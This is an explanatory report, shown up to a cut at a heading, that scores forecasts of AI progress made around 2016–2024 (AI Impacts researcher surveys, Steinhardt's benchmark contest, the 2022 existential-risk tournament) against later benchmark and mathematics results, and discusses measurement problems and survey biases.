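# AI progress measured against the expectations of 2020, and whether people discount it

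## What the claim says, and where AI stood in 2020

Between about 2019 and 2021, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, professional forecasters and critics of the field recorded what they expected machines to be able to do, and by when. Some named a year for a particular feat. Others put probabilities on test scores, or listed tasks they thought could never be done with the methods of the day. A 2016 survey of 352 researchers belongs with these expectations because it was still the standard reference at the time. Enough years have passed to compare many of these expectations with what AI systems went on to do.

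Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated AI. Those 18 months fall in 2025 and 2026, so the result can't settle whether expectations in 2020 were too low. The claim that people underestimated AI often comes with two others, that people dismiss progress once it has happened and that they change the test once a machine passes it. All three could be true, but they need different evidence, and people who argue about AI tend to shift from one to another.

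### Three claims

Checking whether the forecasts were too low requires dated forecasts, outcomes defined precisely enough to tell whether they happened, and records of when they did. It also requires including the forecasts that turned out well, since any group would look foolish if judged only by its famous mistakes.

People discount past progress when they judge change that has already happened to be smaller or less important than the record shows. Testing for this requires comparing their judgements of the past, rather than their forecasts, with what changed. For example, a survey could ask people how far AI has come since 2020 and compare their answers with AI results from 2020 and from the time of the survey.

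Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for an achievement after somebody has met it, so that it no longer counts. Evidence of this requires two statements from the same person, or at least the same group, one from before the achievement and one from after. If one critic demanded good chess in 1990 and a different critic demands good poetry now, neither has moved the goalposts.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between underestimating progress, discounting it and moving the goalposts. In 2020, three teachers each predict the year in which a program will write a history essay worth a B, and in 2023 a program does it. Ana predicted 2035. She says she is astonished and agrees that the essay is what she had been predicting, so her only error was to underestimate the pace of progress. Ben correctly predicted 2023 and still agrees that a B essay was the test and that the program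 passed it, but he discounts the progress, telling a pollster in 2026 that programs have hardly changed since 2020. Chloe also predicted 2023 and thinks the change since 2020 has been enormous, but she now says that only an original thesis would have counted, so she has moved the goalposts.

### GPT-3 and its scores

The best-known AI system of 2020 was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When given a question, it continues with something that looks like an answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), mostly from web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

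Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Users of GPT-3 instead typed the task into a prompt. A "zero-shot" prompt holds only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt adds one solved example, and a "few-shot" prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters. Adding examples could improve results greatly. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with the letters cycled round ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), it restored about 4% of them from the instruction alone and 38% when the prompt included examples.

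GPT-3's results were uneven. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers without error, but got 80% of three-digit sums right, about a quarter of four-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorising doesn't explain this, since only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in the training text, and many wrong answers lacked a carried 1. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, while applicants had averaged 57%. Brown and colleagues showed short news articles to groups of about 80 Americans, who told GPT-3's articles from real ones 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, tended to lose coherence over long passages, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.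 Its makers expected that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits.

Two benchmarks provide the baseline. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. On MATH, the final answer must exactly match the correct one.

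| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Best model at the time of publication | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (guessing gives 25%) | 43.9% | 48.9% (UnifiedQA, a smaller model with fine-tuning on other question sets) | 34.5% for online crowd workers; about 89.8% for experts |
| MATH (no options to guess from) | 5.2% | 6.9% (GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with extra mathematical training) | 40% to 90% for six university students |

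The human figures are rough. The MMLU paper estimated expert performance from 95th-percentile exam results, with educated guesses where those were missing. The MATH figures come from six students who did 20 problems each. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and a student who doesn't like mathematics scored 40%.

GPT-3's MMLU scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. The version with 13 billion parameters had scored 26% overall, no better than guessing, so extrapolating from the smaller versions would have suggested that the large one would do no better. GPT-3 was also poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence didn't match how often it was right. In some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage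 points. For example, it answered with 97.5% confidence that a human body cell has 23 chromosomes, which is the number of pairs.

The outlook seemed worse on MATH. The MATH team calculated that, if the trend with size continued, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 had. They wrote that size alone wouldn't be enough and that large improvements would need new algorithms. This was a conditional claim, though it is easy to misquote as a prediction that machines would stay below 40%. The team also found that models scored lower when they wrote out their working before answering.

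By late 2026 that last finding has reversed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to extra computing power for intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November announcement of its newest models, lists three working electronic devices designed from scratch, two solved problems in the physics of black holes, and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which one engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to make an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop and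 has windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. The score table in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists the same model at 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and at 74.2%, with tools allowed, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Performance is still uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it; in February they found that leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

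### How wrong is a wrong forecast?

One can measure forecast error in benchmark points, in years, or by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For example, in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt published expert forecasts for MMLU, a test he co-wrote. The forecasts were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. In December 2021 *Scaling Language Models* reported 60% for the model Gopher, and in March 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported 67.6% for the model Chinchilla.

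The forecast for June 2022 was at least 10.5 points too low, with three months of the forecast period still to run. A score that the forecasters expected in June 2023 had arrived by March 2022, at least 15 months early. We can't tell from either number how surprised they should have been, because that depends on how they had spread their probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster had drawn a bell curve around 57.1% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another had used the same center with a standard deviation of 10. The first would have given a score of 67.6% or more a chance of just under 2%, and the second about 15%. The first forecaster would have made a much worse mistake, even though both missed by the same number of points. Even so, one 2% event proves little, since such events do happen. Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. If someone is well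 calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should come true.

Another weakness of points is that the same gain means different things at different parts of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Analysts therefore often convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the second gain is nearly four times as large as the first.

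The choice of measure, and of what to average over, can reverse the conclusion about whether AI progress beat expectations. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and found the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both findings can be true, because the 32 milestones also include tasks such as folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds, which machines had not mastered when Asterisk looked. Forecasts for such a mixed list can be about right on average even if the language milestones arrive early.

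### Why old and new scores are hard to compare

People build benchmarks out of tasks that current systems fail. MMLU was written because models had reached roughly human scores on two earlier suites of language tests, each within about a year of its release. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, used items chosen to be hard for models and easy for people. A low score in 2020 therefore partly reflects how the questions were chosen, and a chart that starts with MMLU and MATH has a lot of room to rise and almost none to fall. Such a chart also leaves out whatever machines could already do in 2020, and any work that nobody managed to turn into a test.

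A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. MATH has reached this point, with recent commercial systems scoring above 90% according to *RIMO* (2025). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation across 60 language benchmarks. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is 0.78 when the gap is half as large as the uncertainty and 0.02 when it is twice as large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, at 0.7 or above.

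That count is rough. To keep very long tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n, so MMLU's 14,079 scored questions count as about 119. Other reasonable settings put most benchmarks in a different band, though their ranking barely changes. The index can also be high when the leading models all have similarly low scores, which doesn't indicate mastery. When scores are near the maximum and the test is a good one, saturation may mean that machines can do the task. In either case, the benchmark is of little use for measuring later progress.

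Versions and test conditions also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 2026, using a selected sample of 62 systems. Some of that evidence comes from METR, a research group that estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. Seven systems had results both before and after METR revised its measurements. A doubling under the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings under the new one, so joining the two series would make a change in measurement look like a change in AI. For MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the size of the difference depends on the scale used. Across six systems, a gain of one percentage point on the old test corresponded to 1.3 points on the new one, but in log-odds the gains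 matched almost one for one. Six systems are very few, and Costa's test could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more.

Even with the version fixed, scores depend on the test conditions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with five solved examples in each prompt and about 37.7% with none. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) offered MATH with or without worked solutions in the prompt, so a "MATH score" could already mean two things in 2022. Results can also be corrected later. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for OSWorld was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

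There is also less public data than the number of charts suggests. Predicting time horizons from the computing power used in training requires both figures, which Costa found for only seven of the 62 systems. Developers of closed models had mostly not disclosed the computing power, and METR had not measured any of the open models in the sample. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's programme, so an error in METR's methods would affect nearly three quarters of them. Costa concludes only that forecasters should state the benchmark version, the tools and computing budget behind each score, and how far their sources depend on one another. Few predictions from 2020 include such details.

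Finally, a machine may be able to do a task long before many people use it for that task. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that those who predicted fast improvement have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, cites a global survey of workers by the accountancy firm PwC in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Adoption also varies by place, and Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Suppose one person predicted in 2020 that software would be able to draft a sound contract by 2025, and another predicted that most lawyers would let it. We could settle the first forecast by reading the best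 system's drafts, but we would learn almost nothing from them about the second.

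## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 asking people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do various things. Respondents estimate when each will be feasible, regardless of whether anyone will adopt it. A similar survey that another group ran in late 2019, a few months before GPT-3, is the closest thing to a poll of the field in 2020.

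### Five surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey. Grace and her co-authors wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

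In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Respondents gave this even odds by 2060, almost the same date that researchers in 2016 had given for every task. The 2019 target was easier, so its forecast date should have been earlier. Either researchers had become a little more pessimistic by 2019 or, more likely, few of them paid close attention to the definition.

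AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. In 2023 it expanded from two conferences to six publication venues, which explains much of the jump in sample size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

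| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Late 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 17% | 2060 (lower bar) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts originally published that figure, but it shifted by a year after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

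In the published analyses up to 2023, these dates come from an average of the researchers' forecasts, not from the middle researcher's answer, though people often call them medians. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI by 2047 chances of 5%, 60% and 85%. The average is 50%, so the survey's date is 2047, although the middle researcher thinks HLMI will more likely than not arrive by then.

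Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the revisions suggest that researchers had been too slow to update. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by another five years by the end of 2024. If forecasters use their evidence well, an observer shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, yet the two large moves were in the same direction. However, different people answered each survey, and the revisions don't show that the new dates are right.

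### Why jobs come decades after tasks

In every AI Impacts survey, researchers put the automation of all occupations long after HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or come close. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a critical commentary, argues that the gap makes no sense and that researchers are probably thinking far more clearly when they answer about tasks.

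Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in more than the word "occupation". Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents have to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they already have a hard case in mind. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). They also suggested that people may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not a task, or may start to answer about what employers would adopt instead of what is feasible. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, but that could hardly explain a 69-year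 gap unless researchers thought a collapse of science quite likely, so the hard cases seem a better explanation.

A second framing effect appears in all the questions. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name the years by which the chance of an event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance that the event will happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. In 2023, the forecasts of researchers who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the forecasts of those who named chances reached it after 34 years. AI Impacts combines the two sets of forecasts with equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

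The raw answers show that some of these beliefs are not firm. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the 2023 data before any curve-fitting. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of automating every occupation within 50 years, but a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the HLMI answer and far from the one for occupations.

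To address this, Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate, which gives automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Researchers disagreed enormously about the 2048 figure, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60%. He also found that other people had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the one for occupations. A writer can therefore quote the 2023 survey correctly to show that researchers were complacent, using the occupations date of 2116, or that they were alarmed, using the HLMI date of 2047.

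### Ten milestones

The forecasts for single tasks are more useful here because the predicted dates for many of them have passed. AI Impacts kept all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in later rounds and had added seven more by 2023. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

The surveys don't establish when machines achieved each task. AI Impacts kept asking about every 2016 task, including any that Grace and colleagues thought machines had already done. The "reached" column below therefore gives the year of an early public result that seems to fit the task's wording, and a stricter or looser reading would change several of the dates. In 2023, researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks even odds of being achieved within ten years. The table shows these forecasts as "2033 or sooner".

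| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Reached | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2033 or sooner | Not by 2023 | A large lab might have managed it, had one tried |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2033 or sooner | 2019 (Pluribus) | It beat professionals in a research match, not in the tournament |
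| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using video of the screen | 2022 | 2033 or sooner | Not as worded | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but used data from the game instead of video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2033 or sooner | Not by 2023 | Demonstrations rarely test speed and quality together |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2033 or sooner | About 2023 (GPT-4) | Quality varies by language, and there is no agreed test |
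| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2033 or sooner | 2021 (Codex) | The training text included textbook algorithms |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2033 or sooner | 2023 (GPT-4) | It must also pass plagiarism detectors, which may or may not include detectors of AI text |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2033 or sooner | 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | It scored 118 out of 120, but on the previous year's paper and with a large computing budget |
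| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2045 | 2026 | The machine must also come up with the theorems |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 | Prize rules are stricter than the survey's wording |

For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave dates that were on average one year earlier in 2023. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results. Researchers now gave later dates for 15 of them, even though their date for HLMI had moved closer.

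Part of this apparent loss of confidence comes from the method. Researchers estimated how many years away each task was, and the gamma distribution fitted to their answers covers only positive numbers. A researcher who thought in October 2023 that GPT-4 could already write the history essay could at best give a number close to zero. Once a forecast date has passed, as it had for Angry Birds, any answer makes the date later. The long-range forecasts could move either way, and those in mathematics moved much closer. The date for even odds of matching the best Putnam entrants went from 2050 to 2033 or sooner, and the date for even odds of producing publishable theorems went from 2066 to 2045.

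### Was the 2016 survey right?

The nine milestones in the table that date from 2016 can support either Scott Alexander's favourable verdict in Asterisk in 2023 or Planned Obsolescence's emphasis on the surprises in language. Poker and translation arrived within about a year of the forecast. Code and essays came about three years early, the Putnam 25 years early and publishable theorems 40 years early. Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry were late. The median of all nine was a year early, which is excellent forecasting and fits Alexander's verdict. The six that machines reached came about 12 years early on average, or two years early without the two mathematical milestones.

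Both methods are biased. Averaging only the milestones that machines have reached leaves out any that are overdue. Long-range forecasts add another bias, because by 2026 a forecast for 2050 can have proved too late but not yet too early. Researchers in 2016 also expected a machine to write a bestselling book by 2049 and to work as a surgeon by 2053, and either forecast could still prove too early. The forecasts for the Putnam and the journal theorems were likewise unresolved when Alexander wrote, so he could hardly have counted them as errors.

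The late milestones are also weaker evidence of overestimation than they seem, because the survey asks whether a top lab could reach each one within a year if it chose to. The labs with the most money had largely moved on to language models, so perhaps no lab with the means to build a champion Angry Birds player wanted to. This explanation doesn't apply to folding laundry, which several well-funded robotics companies have been trying to automate.

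Counting tasks also gives Angry Birds the same weight as publishable mathematics. The 2016 list has no entry for a single program that translates, writes code and produces history essays. Researchers forecast these tasks separately, and their dates were off by at most three years. GPT-4 did all three, along with many tasks that weren't on the list. A forecaster could have predicted the correct year for every language task and still been surprised that one program could do so much.

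### The Millennium problems

The largest miss in the series concerns research mathematics. In 2023, researchers thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. In December 2024 the median estimate for such a problem was about 2054, as Todd notes. That was about four years later than the 2023 estimate, although the estimate for HLMI had moved five years earlier, to 2042.

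By these forecasts, machines would outdo people at every task about 12 years before they solved a famous open problem. It seems likely that researchers answered the two questions separately and never compared them, although the order is defensible, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that has defeated all of them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This was 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before its median forecast date. AI Impacts happened to publish the forecast that same month. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

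As a rough illustration, a researcher who expected the same chance of success every year, with even odds of success within 30 years, would have given about a 4% chance to a solution within 21 months. One 4% event wouldn't prove much, but AI has solved more than one open problem, and the Putnam result came 25 years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. These successes aren't independent, since the same advances lie behind many of them, so they are strong evidence that researchers underestimated AI in mathematics and weaker evidence about AI in general.

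Forecasters who followed AI more closely did somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That condition is easier to meet than a solution by AI alone, but the forecast is still much more aggressive than a 50% chance by 2054. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, which models were already doing in tests, and producing original insights.

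The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize for solving a problem of this kind only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. The survey question is only about when the feat becomes feasible, so the milestone could be met before a prize is awarded. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wouldn't count under either standard, because Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

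The milestone on journal theorems is harder to settle. It requires machines to prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, and also to come up with the theorems. Solving hundreds of open problems satisfies "routinely" on most readings, but people had posed those problems. Someone who thinks choosing a good question is central to mathematics could reasonably say machines haven't reached the milestone.

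*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an October essay on AI and research mathematics, reports that several mathematicians expect the AI companies to lose interest soon and mathematics to return to roughly how it was before. The essay dismisses this as wishful thinking. It adds that nobody understands well why the models sometimes perform so strongly, so even specialists have a poor sense of what AI will do next. If that is right, publishing papers about AI gives a researcher less of an advantage in forecasting it than one might think.

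### Who the surveys miss

Grace and colleagues accept part of this point. They say their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI. The surveys are good evidence of what people who publish at the main conferences believed when surveyed, but much weaker evidence of when AI advances will happen or of what the best-informed people thought.

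Most of those invited never reply, and the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias by traits such as career stage or region, but the AI timelines of people who didn't answer are unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this type may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, surveying the whole field would have produced even later dates and an even larger error on mathematics. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the robustness of the surveys.

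The mix of respondents affects the results. In 2023, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The number of answers per question also varies a lot. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so each task's date is based on answers from about 250 people rather than all 2,778.

A more serious gap is at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. The missing staff may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth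 than the people at frontier labs. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The second study compares staff with the public, so it doesn't measure how far they differ from published authors. Company staff also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, though they see unreleased models that academics don't.

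With more company staff in the 2024 sample, the predicted dates would therefore probably have been earlier, perhaps including the one for the Millennium problems. This problem affects the 2016 and 2019 predictions less. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI still published much of their best work at NeurIPS and ICML in those years, so their researchers were among those sent the questions.

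## Forecasting contests scored against results

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, forecasting contests reward accuracy with money or a ranking. Their organisers decide in advance what will count as the answer. Most contests also ask for a spread of probabilities, not just a single figure.

Paid contests usually use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

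### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

Steinhardt's 2021 forecasts for MMLU came from a contest that his research group at Berkeley opened that August on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The 60 to 70 participants were more used to questions about world politics than about AI. They predicted the best scores in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, MATH and two computer vision benchmarks. One vision benchmark tested whether systems could recognise what happens in short videos, and the other whether they could classify pictures that someone had altered slightly to fool them. Each of the four benchmarks carried $5,000 in prizes over the four years, or about $20 per person per question.

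| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Short videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters' 90% intervals contained both vision results but neither language result. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

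The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, just before the deadline. Until then the best published score had been about 7%, so if the paper had come out a week later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Luck doesn't explain the later years, though. The same forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, well above even their forecast for 2025.

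Small prizes and awkward software may have made the forecasts worse. Hypermind's site limited how widely participants could spread their probabilities, which made some intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his MMLU interval would have contained the result. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

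Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They had no such limit and much better pay. In 2022, Minerva reached a score that they had given models only about a one-in-four chance of beating in 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected even less than the Hypermind crowd. When it forecast 52% for 2025, he wasn't sure that his own range went as high as 50%.

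Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his probabilities for June 2023, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) he scored them alongside everyone else's. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4% by GPT-4, at his 66th. Both are about where a well-calibrated forecaster would expect results to fall. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, had expected slightly faster progress than he did and was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

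Forecasters who expected fast progress also sometimes expected too much. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for June 2023 was 76.3%, with half of its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual result, 69.6%, was just below that range. Some people also had an advantage because they knew unpublished results. One participant in Hypermind's contest knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and sat that question out.

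### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

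Ordinary prizes don't work for a question such as human extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money therefore rewarded other things, including arguments that persuaded other participants and correct predictions of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe. Participants could also earn money by guessing what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other.

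By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
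| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 9.7%. Some of the gap may be because the experts knew more about recent results. Minerva appeared around the time the first forecasts were due, and the superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and at least one cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%.

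The same people expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. So neither group consistently underestimated technology, and the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions.

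Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. As individuals, neither did better than the crude rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute notes that these rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

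The experts were also an unusual group. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. We therefore can't infer much from the experts' better forecasts on AI about what a typical specialist would have predicted.

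### Forecasts for 2025

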